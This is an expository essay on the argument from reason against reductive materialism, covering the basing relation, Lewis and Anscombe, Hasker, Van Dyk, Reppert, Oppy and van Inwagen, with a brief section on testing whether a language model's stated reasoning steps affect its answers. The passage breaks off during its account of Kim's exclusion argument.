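# The epistemic argument against reductive materialism about reasoning

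## What does it take to hold a belief for a reason?

The epistemic argument against reductive materialism is usually called the argument from reason. Reductive materialism is the view that every mental state or process either is a physical one or is fully accounted for by one. According to the argument, if physical processes wholly produce people's beliefs, then people do not hold those beliefs because of the reasons for them, so none of those beliefs, including belief in materialism, is rationally justified. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and literary scholar, popularised the argument in his book *Miracles* (1947), and philosophers have criticised and revised it since.

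*The Argument from Reason and the Dual Process Reply* (Moore, 2022) gives the example of Tran, who believes that Socrates is mortal. His reason is that this follows from two of his other beliefs, that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human. Tran can also be described physically. While he has his reason, his brain is in a physical state, P1. Sodium ions enter neurons, voltages change, the neurons release neurotransmitters towards other neurons, and P1 brings about a later state, P2, in which Tran believes that Socrates is mortal. P1 was physically sufficient to produce P2, and a description of the ions and voltages need not mention Socrates, mortality, or the fact that one claim follows from another.

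Does Tran believe his conclusion because of his premises, or because of the ions? Many philosophers answer "both", and much of the literature is about whether they are entitled to. What is at stake in that answer is easier to see once we know what "because" has to mean when we say that he believes his conclusion because of his premises.

### Causes and reasons

A cause of a belief is whatever produces or sustains it, such as a blow to the head or wishful thinking. A reason for a belief is a consideration that counts in favour of it. People often have reasons that don't affect what they think or do. Philosophers who study action distinguish "normative" reasons, which favour an action, from "motivating" reasons, which are the ones for which someone acts (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reasons for Action*, 2016).

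Moore illustrates the gap with a hiker, Samir, who is pulling a man up from the edge of a cliff when he recognises him as a bitter enemy. Samir thinks about letting him fall. While he is still thinking, his strength gives out, he loses his grip and the man falls. Samir had a reason to let go, and he did let go, but not for that reason. Donald Davidson, whose 1963 paper on the subject shaped most later work, held that a person acts for a reason when the reason causes the action.

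The same gap exists for beliefs. Moore describes two jurors at one trial. The first hears substantial evidence that the defendant is innocent and comes to believe it on the strength of that evidence. The second hears the same evidence but stays undecided. Being superstitious, he consults his horoscope, reads that he should see the best in people today, and concludes that the defendant is innocent. Both jurors are right, and both have the same good evidence.

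Epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and justification) say that both jurors have *propositional justification*, meaning that each has good reasons for the proposition. Only the first juror has *doxastic justification*, which requires her to hold the belief because of those reasons. The *basing relation* connects her belief to the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it as the relation that holds between a reason and a belief when the reason is one for which the person holds the belief.

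The second juror's missing connection matters, on the usual account, because without it he is right only by luck, even though he has evidence for his belief. In Moore's example, Sally spins around until she is dizzy, points in a random direction and announces that Montreal is that way. Even if she happens to be right, she doesn't know where Montreal is, as she would if she had asked three truckers who had just come back from there and studied some maps. The horoscope juror is like the dizzy Sally with a good map in her pocket. He could have known, but he didn't use the evidence to reach his belief.

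A belief can be based on good reasons and still be unjustified. Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, imagines two men, Ponens and Lacy, who both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the Spurs will play the Pistons. Both conclude that the Spurs will win. Ponens uses modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". Lacy uses a rule Turri invented, which permits any conclusion from any two premises. Turri stipulates that the premises cause both men to believe the conclusion, and that both regard the premises as an impeccable reason for it. Lacy's belief is still unjustified, since his rule would equally have let him conclude that the Spurs will lose.

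This makes the problem about Tran harder than it first looked. To show that his belief about Socrates is rationally held, a materialist has to show that his premises helped cause it, and did so in the right sort of way.

Silva, in *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?*, challenges the idea that a justified belief must rest on the reasons that justify it. If he is right, the argument against materialism loses a step, regardless of how brains work. But his is a minority position, and most philosophers on both sides of the argument accept that the horoscope juror is missing something.

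### Why most epistemologists take basing to be causal

*Recent Work On The Basing Relation* describes some form of causal analysis as the standard view, but adds that no particular analysis is generally accepted. The causal view is intuitively appealing. Suppose someone believes she will miss her flight because she believes the traffic is heavy. Her belief about the traffic seems to sustain the other belief, and this looks like the same "because" as in "the roof stayed up because of the beam". Ralph Wedgwood, one of several epistemologists Moore quotes on the point, describes it as the "because" of ordinary causal explanation. It is also hard to see what else could separate the two jurors, who have the same evidence and reach the same verdict but differ in what moved them to it.

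One belief can cause another without being the reason for which it is held. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man suddenly sees Sylvia and forms the belief that he sees her. This rattles him so much that he drops his tea and scalds his leg, and he then believes that his leg hurts. The first belief is part of the cause of the second, but it is not his reason for holding it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and a causal theory of basing has to rule such chains out without simply declaring that the causation must be "appropriate".

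The encyclopedia describes several attempts to exclude such cases. Kevin McCain (2012) requires the reason to be a direct cause of the belief, and he understands causes in terms of interventions. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X would change Y in a regular way. This excludes seeing Sylvia as the reason, because it causes the belief only through the pain in the leg. But it also means that the conclusion of a long chain of inferences is based only on the last step, which is not how people usually talk about their reasons. Ru Ye (2020) instead requires the reason to cause the belief *because* the person believes that the reason supports it. Nobody thinks that Sylvia's presence supports a claim about a scalded leg, so the case does not meet this condition. John Turri (2011) requires the whole causal link to display one of the thinker's cognitive traits, such as a habit of reasoning in line with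 modus ponens.

A different objection is that basing a belief on a reason need not involve causation at all. Keith Lehrer (1971) imagined a superstitious lawyer whose client has committed seven murders and is accused of an eighth. The lawyer believes him innocent of the eighth because the cards indicate it. He later finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves the client's innocence, and he recognizes that it does, but the crimes are so horrible that only his faith in the cards lets him keep believing it. Lehrer thought the lawyer could nonetheless know, thanks to the reasoning, that his client was innocent. Alvin Goldman was unconvinced, because it seemed wrong to him to call the belief justified if the cards alone sustain it. Marshall Swain tried to keep both the causal idea and Lehrer's verdict by allowing a belief to be based on reasons that *would* have caused it if the actual cause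 had been absent. The case is complicated enough that it probably should not carry much weight on its own.

*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) lists three rivals to the causal account. On the first, a belief rests on a reason if the reason seems to the person to be a good one. On the second, it depends on whether the person would tend to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. On the third, it depends on what the person would say in the belief's defence if asked. The third account has difficulty with the second juror. He heard all the evidence, so if he is embarrassed about his horoscope, he may well recite the evidence to anyone who asks.

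The choice between these accounts matters for the argument from reason. If basing is not causal, a complete physical cause of Tran's belief does not obviously prevent it from resting on his premises. If basing is causal, the physical cause and the reason seem to compete to explain the belief. That P1 is a cause of the belief does not remove this problem, because a belief can depend causally on a brain state without resting on it as a reason. William Alston, whom Moore cites, makes this point about his own beliefs and physiology.

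### What materialists are committed to

Most current writers say "physicalism" where older ones said "materialism", because physics now deals with fields and waves as well as lumps of matter. The debate depends mainly on two principles, and Moore takes his versions of both from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim.

*Causal completeness* is the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. For Tran, it means that the causes of P2 can always be traced without appealing to anything outside physics.

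*Supervenience* is the principle that there is no mental difference without a physical difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* gives David Lewis's example of pictures made of dots, where two pictures cannot differ in symmetry unless they differ somewhere in their dots. Kim's stronger formulation is that whenever someone has a mental property, they have it in virtue of a physical property that makes it necessary. P2 guarantees that Tran believes Socrates to be mortal.

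Materialists usually hold more than this. Koons, in *Epistemological Objections to Materialism*, gives four theses that he thinks any materialist must affirm. In plain words:

1. Everything that exists and has causal effects, or a nature that science could discover, is somewhere in space and time, and nature is a closed causal system.
2. Every genuine causal explanation rests on the arrangement and motion of fundamental particles with natures of their own. Explanation runs from the bottom up.
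3. Those natures involve no aboutness and no purposes. Anything in the world that is about something (such as a belief) or aims at something reduces to things that are not and do not.
4. The particles exist and have their powers independently of what any mind or society makes of them.

Opponents of materialism differ over which theses they reject. Dualists who think a non-physical mind acts on the body reject the first two. Idealists and pragmatists reject the fourth. Believers in strong emergence, who think wholes can have powers that their parts do not determine, reject the second and third.

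Van Dyk (2020), in *Microphysicalism and Rationality*, quotes the same four conditions but uses them to define a narrower view, *microphysicalism*, which holds that the smallest physical constituents wholly determine how everything else behaves. He thinks a physicalist can reject the second condition and allow wholes to influence their parts. This seems like a fair correction. The third condition calls for similar caution because it requires that thought reduce to something else, which many people who call themselves physicalists deny. An argument that defeats all four conditions taken together may not refute their view.

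The two versions of materialism differ in how they relate Tran's reason, M1, to P1. On the reductive version, M1 is identical to P1, as water is to H2O, so his reason causes his belief because P1 does. On the non-reductive version, M1 is distinct from P1, though P1 guarantees it. Creatures with quite different brains could then share a belief, but if P1 already causes Tran's belief, M1 may play no part in causing it. Philosophers call this the exclusion problem. The reductive materialist avoids it but has to explain how an electrochemical event can be a reason.

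### Good reasoning and true belief

Some processes are *rationally assessable*, meaning that it makes sense to judge them as good or bad reasoning, as well as to ask whether their results are true. A thermometer can give the wrong temperature, but it can't commit a fallacy, because only something capable of reasoning can reason badly. Van Dyk notes that "rational" has two opposites: "irrational", which is a criticism, and "non-rational", which applies to things like office chairs and gnats and is not a criticism.

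Whether a belief is justified is a separate question from whether it is true. Van Dyk's example of bad reasoning is someone who knows that rain makes the sidewalks wet, sees wet sidewalks and concludes that it is raining. He may well be right, but his inference explains his belief without justifying it, since a sprinkler would have left the sidewalks just as wet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of a physicist in the late 1700s who accepted Newton's theory on excellent grounds. His belief was justified, although Einstein later showed that it was false.

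A materialist therefore has to explain both how brains come to produce true beliefs and how a brain process can be good or bad *as reasoning*. There are plausible accounts of the first, since an animal with false beliefs about cliffs tends not to survive. The argument from reason challenges the materialist's ability to explain the second.

### Machines that state their reasons

A language model is a computer program built around a neural network, a large mathematical function whose settings come from training on a great deal of text. It takes in some text, computes what is likely to come next, adds a word or a piece of a word, and repeats. The intermediate numbers the network computes are its *activations*. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next one, so the steps can affect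 the answer. But the answer can also depend on activations that are not reflected in the text.

Given the premises that Socrates is human and that all humans are mortal, a language model will typically restate them and conclude that Socrates is therefore mortal. The model's computation fully accounts for how it produced those words, which also express reasons for the conclusion. One can ask whether those reasons played any part in the computation without settling whether the model has beliefs at all.

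It is very hard to find out whether a juror's stated reason made a difference to his verdict, because nobody can rerun the trial with one piece of evidence missing and the juror otherwise exactly as he was. Researchers can do something close to this with a model. They can delete or alter a written step, or change the activations directly, then run the model again from the same starting point and see whether the answer changes. This puts McCain's idea of an intervention into practice, and it can show whether a stated reason made a difference to the answer. That alone doesn't show that the inference from the reason to the answer was good, since Lacy's premises made a difference to his conclusion too.

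## How does the argument against materialism run?

The argument from reason is older than Lewis's book. Oppy (2022), in *Anti-Naturalistic Arguments from Reason*, discusses versions by nine authors. The earliest, from 1879, is by Arthur Balfour, a philosopher who later became British prime minister. Balfour criticized evolutionists who start from some basic beliefs and infer from them that nature produced all beliefs, including the basic ones, in a way that makes any of them doubtful. He thought this reasoning undermines itself, because the evolutionists' grounds for doubting their basic beliefs depend on those beliefs being certain. Oppy replies that people don't have to regard their starting points as certain, only as more plausible than the alternatives.

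That seems a good answer to Balfour, but later versions of the argument don't depend on certainty. In *Possible Worlds* (1927), the biologist J. B. S. Haldane put the worry in terms of reasons. If the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determine his mental processes, he wrote, "I have no reason to suppose that my beliefs are true", and therefore no reason to suppose that his brain consists of atoms.

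Haldane first argues that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determine his mental processes, he has no reason to think his beliefs are true. He then concludes that he has no reason to believe his brain is made of atoms. Nearly every later version repeats this second step. The first step needs more support than he gave it, since atoms also determine the reading on a thermometer, and we often have good reason to trust a thermometer. Oppy, who doubts that Haldane meant to attack naturalism, objects to the words "determined wholly". Oppy thinks that mental processes are processes in networks of neurons, and that evolution, society and a person's surroundings all help shape them.

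### Lewis, Anscombe and the revised chapter

Lewis quoted Haldane in *Miracles* (1947) and tried to supply the missing support. He argued against naturalism, the view that nature is all there is, which includes materialism and some looser views. He said naturalists must regard the mind as one more product of what he called the Total System, which is not rational. All our thoughts would then result from irrational causes, and Lewis held that a thought is not valid if irrational causes fully explain it.

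On 2 February 1948 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe read a paper against this chapter to the Socratic Club in Oxford. She thought Lewis's argument was bad, but as a Catholic she was not defending naturalism.

Her first objection was to the word "irrational". Wishful thinking is an irrational cause of belief, and we rightly trust a belief less when we learn that it came from wishful thinking. The firing of neurons is a *non-rational* cause, and we can't judge whether someone reasoned well from the fact that neurons were involved in his belief. Lewis's rule sounds right because we think of wishful thinking when we read it, but he needed it to hold for neurons too.

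She also asked what Lewis meant by "valid". We explain the difference between valid and invalid reasoning by showing that some conclusions follow from their premises and others do not. A naturalist can give that explanation too. Lewis later conceded that "valid" was a bad word for what he had in mind, which was whether reasoning reliably leads to the truth.

Her last objection concerned "why", "because" and "explanation". She thought Lewis wrote "as if there were a fixed place for 'the explanation'", so that once someone has filled it there is nothing more to explain. But what counts as a full explanation depends on what the person asking wants to know. If Peter's wife asks why he is boiling water, "He wants a cup of tea" is a full explanation, but it is no use to a physicist. Van Dyk adds the example of a furnace that has just come on. It can be true at once that it came on because the room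 fell below 20 degrees, because Tom opened the door, and because a metal strip in the thermostat bent and closed a circuit.

"Why do you believe that?" is similarly ambiguous. Someone who asks it may want the history of the belief or the grounds for it. Someone who asks for the grounds wants an argument, which we judge without any knowledge of brains. Anscombe concluded that if a man has good reasons, and they are genuinely his, then his thought is rational "whatever causal statements we make about him".

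The juror who trusted his horoscope had excellent evidence available, but it was not his reason. Most epistemologists think that evidence becomes someone's reason by helping to cause his belief. If they are right, at least some causal statements about him do matter. Anscombe's conclusion is safe only if a reason can be "genuinely his" without being a cause. Her point about "irrational" does not need this assumption, and I know of no good reply to it on Lewis's behalf.

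Lewis accepted that point and rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition. He changed "irrational causes" to "non-rational causes" and centred the argument on the two senses of "because". In his example, "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday" gives a cause of the illness. "Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet" gives a ground for believing he is ill, though staying in bed did not cause the illness.

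Lewis argued that when someone reasons well, the ground for a belief must also cause the belief. He held that this happens when one thought causes another by being *seen* to be a ground for it. He then asked how this could occur if every event already has its place in a chain of physical causes. If those causes were going to produce the belief anyway, it is hard to see what difference the grounds could make.

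Anscombe returned to the exchange in the introduction to her collected papers (1981). She still thought her criticisms of the first version were fair, and she found much to criticise in the second. But she said that the new chapter came closer to the real depth and difficulty of the problem, and that the rewriting showed Lewis's honesty and seriousness. She thought nobody had yet answered his question about how the grounds for a belief are connected with why someone actually comes to hold it. Epistemologists now discuss this question under the name "the basing relation".

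Oppy thinks that even the revised wording fails. The tree in his garden sometimes causes him to think that there is a tree in his garden, and the tree is not rational. So some thoughts have non-rational causes, and if causes of causes count, every thought does. This is a fair reply to anyone who objects to non-rational causes as such, but Lewis's revised worry was about beliefs that such causes explain *completely*, so that the grounds for the beliefs play no part in the explanation.

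### The argument in numbered premises

The philosopher William Hasker gave the argument its modern form in 1973. Van Dyk, who reconstructs it, quotes three conditions that Hasker placed on being rationally justified in accepting a conclusion. In plain words:

- The person would not have accepted the conclusion without being aware of reasons for it.
- He would not have accepted it if those reasons had not been good ones.
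- Rational insight, following principles of sound reasoning, guided him to it.

Hasker then compares the physical laws that describe which state a brain will go into next with the principles of sound inference, which prescribe what the person should conclude next. The two sometimes agree, but if materialism is true, the brain follows the physical laws whenever they disagree. Hasker concludes that the principles of inference would then be "inoperative". Similarly, a tram with a satnav on board would turn where the rails turned, whether or not the spoken directions matched.

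Van Dyk thinks that the talk of two kinds of "law" causes needless trouble, and he rebuilds the argument around the relation between premises and conclusion. With that change, and with causal completeness written in, it runs as follows:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Coming to hold a belief is a physical event, or else a physical event guarantees it.
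3. An inference justifies a belief only if the person holds the belief at least partly because the premises support it.
4. If a physical event has a sufficient physical cause, then only physical things help to explain that event or anything it guarantees.
5. The fact that certain premises support a conclusion is not a physical thing and does not reduce to one.
6. So nobody holds a belief because the premises support it (from 1, 2, 4 and 5).
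7. So no inference justifies any belief (from 3 and 6).
8. Anyone who is justified in believing materialism is justified by an inference.
9. So nobody is justified in believing materialism (from 7 and 8).

Materialists are committed to the first two premises, so the argument's conclusion is conditional on materialism being true. Appealing to uncaused brain events would not help the materialist. If the "because" in premise 3 is causal, an uncaused belief is not held because of anything.

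Premise 3 is stronger than the ordinary basing requirement, which requires only that the person hold the belief because of his premises. A reductive materialist can easily meet the ordinary requirement. He can say that Tran's belief in his premises is the brain state P1, and that P1 caused him to believe that Socrates is mortal. Premise 3 requires more because of people like Lacy, whose premises caused his belief about the Spurs but would just as easily have caused the opposite belief. Under Premise 3, Tran's belief must depend on the fact that his premises support it, and the defender of the argument says that this fact is not something going on in Tran's brain.

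Philosophers have rejected nearly every premise:

- Dualists who think that a non-physical mind acts on the brain reject premise 1. They are not rescuing materialism, since this is the premise that defenders of the argument want everyone to give up.
- Eliminative materialists reject premise 2, because they think that there are no beliefs. They then have to say what they are doing when they argue for their view.
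- Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs, reject premise 3. So does anyone who, like Anscombe, thinks that a man's reasons can be his own whatever caused his belief.
- Those who think that a physical explanation and an explanation by reasons can both be true of one belief reject premise 4. This is the commonest reply.
- Those who think that a physical system can be organised so that its states follow the logical relations between claims reject premise 5, or say that it does no harm. They often point to computers.

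Premise 8 has attracted less attention. Oppy accepts something close to it, provided that "inference" includes choosing the best overall theory given all the evidence. He says naturalists do not need one piece of evidence that settles the matter by itself.

### Arguments about whether inference occurs

According to the numbered argument, people could still make inferences if materialism were true, but those inferences would not justify anything. Van Dyk calls this the *epistemological* version. In the version he calls *ontological*, materialism rules out rational inference altogether. Victor Reppert, the best-known recent defender of the argument from reason, works mostly on the ontological version.

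Reppert (1998), in *The Argument from Reason*, starts from what an atheist takes for granted when he tries to persuade someone by argument. The list has eight items. Among them are that sentences mean something, that people can grasp logical laws, that the content of one belief can help to cause another, and that the same person lasts from the start of the inference to the end of it. Reppert later drew six separate arguments from a list of this sort, and Van Dyk gives them as arguments from:

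1. intentionality, meaning the fact that thoughts are about things;
2. truth;
3. mental causation in virtue of what a thought says;
4. the psychological relevance of logical laws;
5. the unity of consciousness, since a single thinker has to be aware of the premises, the conclusion and the link between them;
6. the reliability of our rational faculties.

Van Dyk is not impressed by these arguments. He traces the third and fourth to Hasker. The sixth is roughly Alvin Plantinga's evolutionary argument, which holds that a naturalist should doubt that evolution made our faculties reliable. Classing it as ontological is a little odd, because unreliable reasoners still reason. The argument from truth depends on one short quotation each from Paul and Patricia Churchland, who are far from typical materialists. The remaining two raise large questions about the mind that philosophers were already debating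 independently of the argument from reason.

Van Dyk's main objection to the ontological version is that Reppert took Hasker's conditions on justified belief and used them as conditions on inference. People often commit fallacies, which are inferences whose premises do not support the conclusion, so inferring cannot require that such support played a part. To account for an inference, a materialist needs only to say that someone's belief in the premises, together with his belief that they support the conclusion, caused him to accept it. If beliefs can be brain states, there is no obvious reason why they could not cause this.

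Justification is a harder case for the materialist because a justified belief needs real support. Van Dyk still rejects two of Hasker's three conditions. He argues against the second with the example of Mary, who believes that Tim has three dollars in his pocket because Tim said so and she knows he is honest. Mary is so gullible that she would have believed him even if she had known he was a liar. Her actual belief still seems justified, so Hasker's second condition is too strong.

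His case against the first condition is weaker. He imagines someone who believes in God entirely because of a religious upbringing but who also has good reasons for the belief, and he counts the belief as justified. Most epistemologists would say that this believer, like the juror with the horoscope, has propositional but not doxastic justification. Van Dyk keeps Hasker's third condition, which he takes to mean that the person must draw the conclusion because he sees that the evidence supports it. Premise 3 above is a version of this condition. Van Dyk's own reading is more demanding, since he thinks the logical relation itself must help cause the belief that the relation holds.

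### What would follow if the argument worked

Together, the premises imply that if materialism is true, no inference justifies anything. They do not imply that materialism is false, because a claim can be true even if nobody is in a position to believe it with justification. Koons distinguishes several ways to extend the argument.

One is what he calls a transcendental argument. Its premises are "if materialism is true, human knowledge is impossible" and "human knowledge is possible", and its conclusion is that materialism is false. The argument can be about knowledge in general or about one area, such as mathematics. Putting the numbered argument in this form would mean adding the premise that some inferences justify beliefs. Hardly anyone will deny this, least of all a materialist who relies on science.

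A more modest argument concerns only whether anyone can know that materialism is true. If its truth would make this knowledge impossible, then materialism is either false or unknowable. Nobody can know a falsehood, so in either case nobody knows that materialism is true. Reppert compares this to the case of a man who tries to prove that no one is ever persuaded by an argument, and who is wrong if he persuades his audience.

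Koons's other kind of objection is about people who *believe* in materialism. A defeater is a consideration that removes or outweighs the justification a belief would otherwise have. If a wall looks red and the painter tells me it is white, I have a reason to think my belief is false. If instead I learn that a red lamp is shining on the wall, I have no new reason to think it isn't red, but its looking red is no longer good evidence that it is. Koons argues that materialists have a defeater because their own view implies that some of their beliefs came from processes with a low chance of producing true ones. Someone who has never accepted materialism does not have this defeater, even if materialism is true.

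The two kinds of objection are connected. Koons suggests that if knowledge of a subject is possible, it should be possible to know something about it while also believing any "robust" truth, meaning one that would still be true if the person came to believe it. Materialism, if true, would be robust. So if materialism is true and believing it destroys all knowledge of a subject, no one could ever have known anything about that subject, and the transcendental argument applies again.

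The numbered argument does not by itself supply Koons's defeater, because it makes no claim about how often our beliefs are true. Beliefs that nobody holds for good reasons could still be mostly true. But a materialist who accepted all the premises would have to deny that he is a materialist because the evidence supports materialism, and that seems to be a serious problem even without the defeater.

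Van Dyk concludes only that the view he attacks is "untenable", not that it is false. He argues that we cannot coherently deny that we make rational inferences, so we must reject whatever is incompatible with them. This argument concerns what we have to assume and does not prove that the assumption is correct. *The Consequences of Neurophysiological Materialism* similarly concludes that we ought to reject materialism even if nobody can disprove it. The essay's main example is the belief that one is now seeing something red. If brain events completely explain that belief, the essay argues, the experience of red contributed nothing to it. An identity theorist, who holds that mental states are brain states, will answer that the experience is one of those brain events.

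A materialist who is confident that inferences justify beliefs, and who thinks the evidence for materialism is good, can also conclude that one of premises 3, 4 and 5 must be wrong. Van Dyk is right that nobody can accept the argument's conclusion and carry on as before. But people can reasonably doubt the philosophical premises about explanation and support, and a materialist is entitled to weigh those premises against his evidence for materialism.

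### A shorter version put to the test

Many statements of the argument are much shorter than nine lines. Oppy examines one that he takes from Reppert's reading of Lewis. Slightly reworded, it is:

1. If non-rational causes can fully explain a belief, then nobody has rationally inferred it.
2. If naturalism is true, non-rational causes can fully explain every belief.
3. There is good reason to accept naturalism only if people can rationally infer it from good evidence.
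4. So there is not, and cannot be, good reason to accept naturalism.

The argument is not valid as it stands. The first two lines imply that if naturalism is true, nobody rationally infers anything. With the third line, they imply at most that *if naturalism is true*, there is no good reason to accept it. The last line omits that condition. If naturalism is false, people might reason well and have good but misleading evidence for it, as physicists in the late 1700s had for Newton's theory.

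Restoring the condition easily repairs the argument and weakens it only a little. Good reasons for naturalism could then exist only if naturalism were false. If knowing that naturalism is true requires good reasons for it, then nobody could know it, which is Koons's more modest conclusion.

Oppy himself objects to the second premise. He accepts the first, since a belief with only non-rational causes cannot result from rational inference. But as an identity theorist, he thinks that rational beliefs are neural states and that rational inference is a kind of neural processing. Suppose that earlier rational beliefs and a rational inference fully explain some new belief. If non-rational causes also fully explained it, those rational beliefs and that rational inference would have to be non-rational, which is absurd. So naturalism does not imply that non-rational causes fully explain every belief.

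Oppy's reply to the four lines is good, but he is not a strict reductive materialist. He denies that everything reduces to physics and that events at small scales determine events at larger ones. He insists only that all causes are natural.

His reply also shows that "non-rational cause" is ambiguous. It may mean an event that is not a piece of reasoning. In that case an identity theorist can deny the second premise, because P1 is both an event in Tran's brain and his belief in his premises. Or it may mean a cause under a description that leaves reasons out. Then a materialist should probably grant the second premise, since Socrates does not appear in the description of sodium ions and voltages. But the first premise now needs a defence, because a description can leave out something that is there, as a complete account of the molecules in Peter's kettle would leave out the tea.

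## Can a belief have both a physical cause and a reason?

Many critics of the argument from reason think that a complete physical account of Tran's belief that Socrates is mortal would leave out his reasons but be consistent with his having them. In their view, ions and voltages caused the belief, his belief that Socrates is human also caused it, and both explanations can be true. Moore calls this the dual process reply and thinks that every version of it fails.

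Peter van Inwagen, a Christian philosopher who is not a naturalist, thinks that Lewis's revised argument doesn't work. In *Argument C. S. Lewisa przeciwko naturalizmowi* (2019), the Polish translation of a 2011 paper, he considers three answers to the question "Why do you think the Earth is round?" Someone might answer that the Earth's shadow on the Moon always has a curved edge, which is a ground for the belief. He might instead name a cause, that his parents and teachers drummed it into him. Or he might answer that the laws of physics and the state of the universe long ago made his belief inevitable. If naturalism is true and the laws are deterministic, every belief has a cause of this third kind. Van Inwagen finds it plausible that if the belief was drummed into someone, the Earth's shadow is not his ground for holding it. He sees no reason to think that the state of the universe long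 ago also rules out that ground.

Van Inwagen's main example is Phoebe, who believes that Lewis fought in the First World War. She believes this because she believes that he said so in his autobiography, and that nobody puts easily detectable falsehoods in an autobiography. Lewis was willing to assume that physical things could have beliefs. If they can, then all three of Phoebe's beliefs are facts about the physical world, and van Inwagen asks why two of them shouldn't cause the third. The ancient universe may have made her belief about Lewis's war service inevitable, but it could have done so by first producing the other two beliefs. Similarly, if a man's malice leads him to kill his wife by putting arsenic in the sugar, the arsenic is still a cause of her death.

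Moore slightly overstates van Inwagen's conclusion by reporting it as the claim that naturalism is consistent with some of our beliefs being grounded in reasoning. Van Inwagen compares himself to a defence lawyer, who has to show only that the prosecutor hasn't proved the charge. He adds that people may believe naturalism is consistent with such beliefs without having a proof, as they believe in free will or the external world without one.

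The chain of causes also doesn't address the hardest part of the problem. The arsenic comes between the malice and the death, but Tran's brain state P1 occurs at the same time as his reason, M1. P1 is already sufficient for P2, the brain state that guarantees his conclusion. To explain M1's role, a materialist has to say how M1 is related to P1.

David Kyle Johnson, who has debated Reppert in several papers, including *Retiring the Argument from Reason* (2018), thinks more than one answer works. As Moore reports his view, reasons may be identical with brain processes or may supervene on them. Either way, nobody could change Tran's reasons without changing his neurons, so the reasons are relevant to what he concludes. And since his neurons guarantee that he has those reasons, the reasons must be present when he draws the conclusion. Moore answers the two possibilities separately, and they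 need different defences.

### If the reason is a brain state

On the reductive view, M1 is P1. P1 caused Tran's belief, so his reason caused it. The materialist can accept premise 4, that only physical things help to explain an event with a sufficient physical cause, because Tran's reason is a physical thing.

Many philosophers think that creatures with very different brains could share a belief. If so, the belief can't be identical with any one kind of brain state. Kistler, who defends a form of reductive materialism in *The Material Mind*, doubts that mental properties vary this much in their physical basis. Neuroscientists study vision in macaques and cats, and simple learning in a sea slug, on the assumption that these animals share the relevant mechanisms with us. Kistler thinks the success of this research supports the assumption. It is less clear that this success supports a similar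 assumption for beliefs about Socrates.

Moore also points out that some physicalists define the physical as whatever is not mental. On that definition, a state that was both mental and physical would be both mental and not mental. But the philosophers he quotes are mostly talking about the basic properties in physics, such as charge and spin. Someone can deny that electrons have beliefs and still hold that a few billion suitably arranged neurons do.

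His next objection is about which of P1's properties explains why it causes P2. Green pears tip a scale because of their mass, not their colour, even though the same pears are both heavy and green. Likewise, P1 may be Tran's reason, but it seems to cause P2 because of its pattern of neural firing. The fact that P1 is a belief about Socrates would then be as irrelevant to causing P2 as the pears' colour is to tipping the scale.

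Davidson, who held that mental events are physical events, thought that events have causes and effects, but that it makes no sense to say an event caused something "as mental" or "as physical". This is hard to accept, since the question makes sense when we ask it about the pears.

A better answer is that the mental *property* is also identical with a physical one. A pear's mass and greenness are two properties, and it can keep one while losing the other. But if believing that Socrates is human just is having a certain kind of neural organisation, then there aren't two properties in Tran's brain, one of which might have no effects. Moore replies that anyone who calls a state both mental and physical has ascribed two properties to it, but this doesn't follow, because two descriptions can ascribe the same property, as when someone says that a glass contains water and then that it contains H2O.

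Moore's last objection would apply even then. He argues that P1 is an electrochemical process and that such processes are "arational", so Tran's belief has only an arational cause. He says the identity does not "magically render" the process rational. This seems to beg the question. As in Oppy's reply to the four-line argument, if P1 is a reason, then it was wrong to call it "arational". Moore takes the identity to show that the reason is arational, but it could equally show that the neural process is rational.

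So a lot depends on whether the identity is true, and Taliaferro (2025), in *The Argument from Reason Revisited*, denies that it is. If A is B, whatever is true of A is true of B. But he argues against Oppy that we could know all about someone's brain without knowing what she is thinking. When two names do refer to one thing, we can usually check, for example by examining the composition of water or following a masked robber until he takes off his mask. Taliaferro says that no amount of searching the brain reveals conscious thinking.

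Taliaferro's argument from what we could know is weak, because people knew a good deal about water before they knew anything about H2O. His point about searching the brain is more serious. But chemists found out what water is by looking for what does the things that water does, not for something wet among the atoms. A neuroscientist could similarly look for a state that does what Tran's belief does. It would arise when someone tells him that Socrates was a man, and it would lead him, if he also believes that all humans are mortal, to conclude that Socrates is mortal. This approach looks more promising for beliefs than for pains or the experience of red, and Taliaferro's argument covers both thoughts and feelings.

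Another weak point of the identity reply is that what a belief is about may depend partly on things outside the head. If so, believing something about Socrates is not identical to any property of Tran's neurons alone.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Materialists who find identity too strict say that M1 is distinct from P1, although P1 guarantees it, and so they face the exclusion problem. Jaegwon Kim's argument, applied to Tran, goes roughly as follows:

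1. P2 guarantees that Tran believes that Socrates is mortal. So if M1 is to produce this belief, it has to do so by producing P2.
2. By causal completeness, P2 has a sufficient physical cause, namely P1.
3. M1 and P1 are distinct.
4. An event can't have two sufficient causes at the same time, except in cases of genuine overdetermination.
5. This is not a case of genuine overdetermination.
6. So M1 doesn't cause P2, and Tran's reason didn't produce his belief.

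A barn fire is genuinely overdetermined if lightning strikes the barn just as someone drops a lit match on the hay. The lightning and the match are independent, and either would have been enough to burn the barn down. Most materialists accept step 5 because M1 and P1 are not independent. Kistler divides the argument into two claims, that mental causation requires "downward" causation, from the mind to the brain, and that there is no downward causation.

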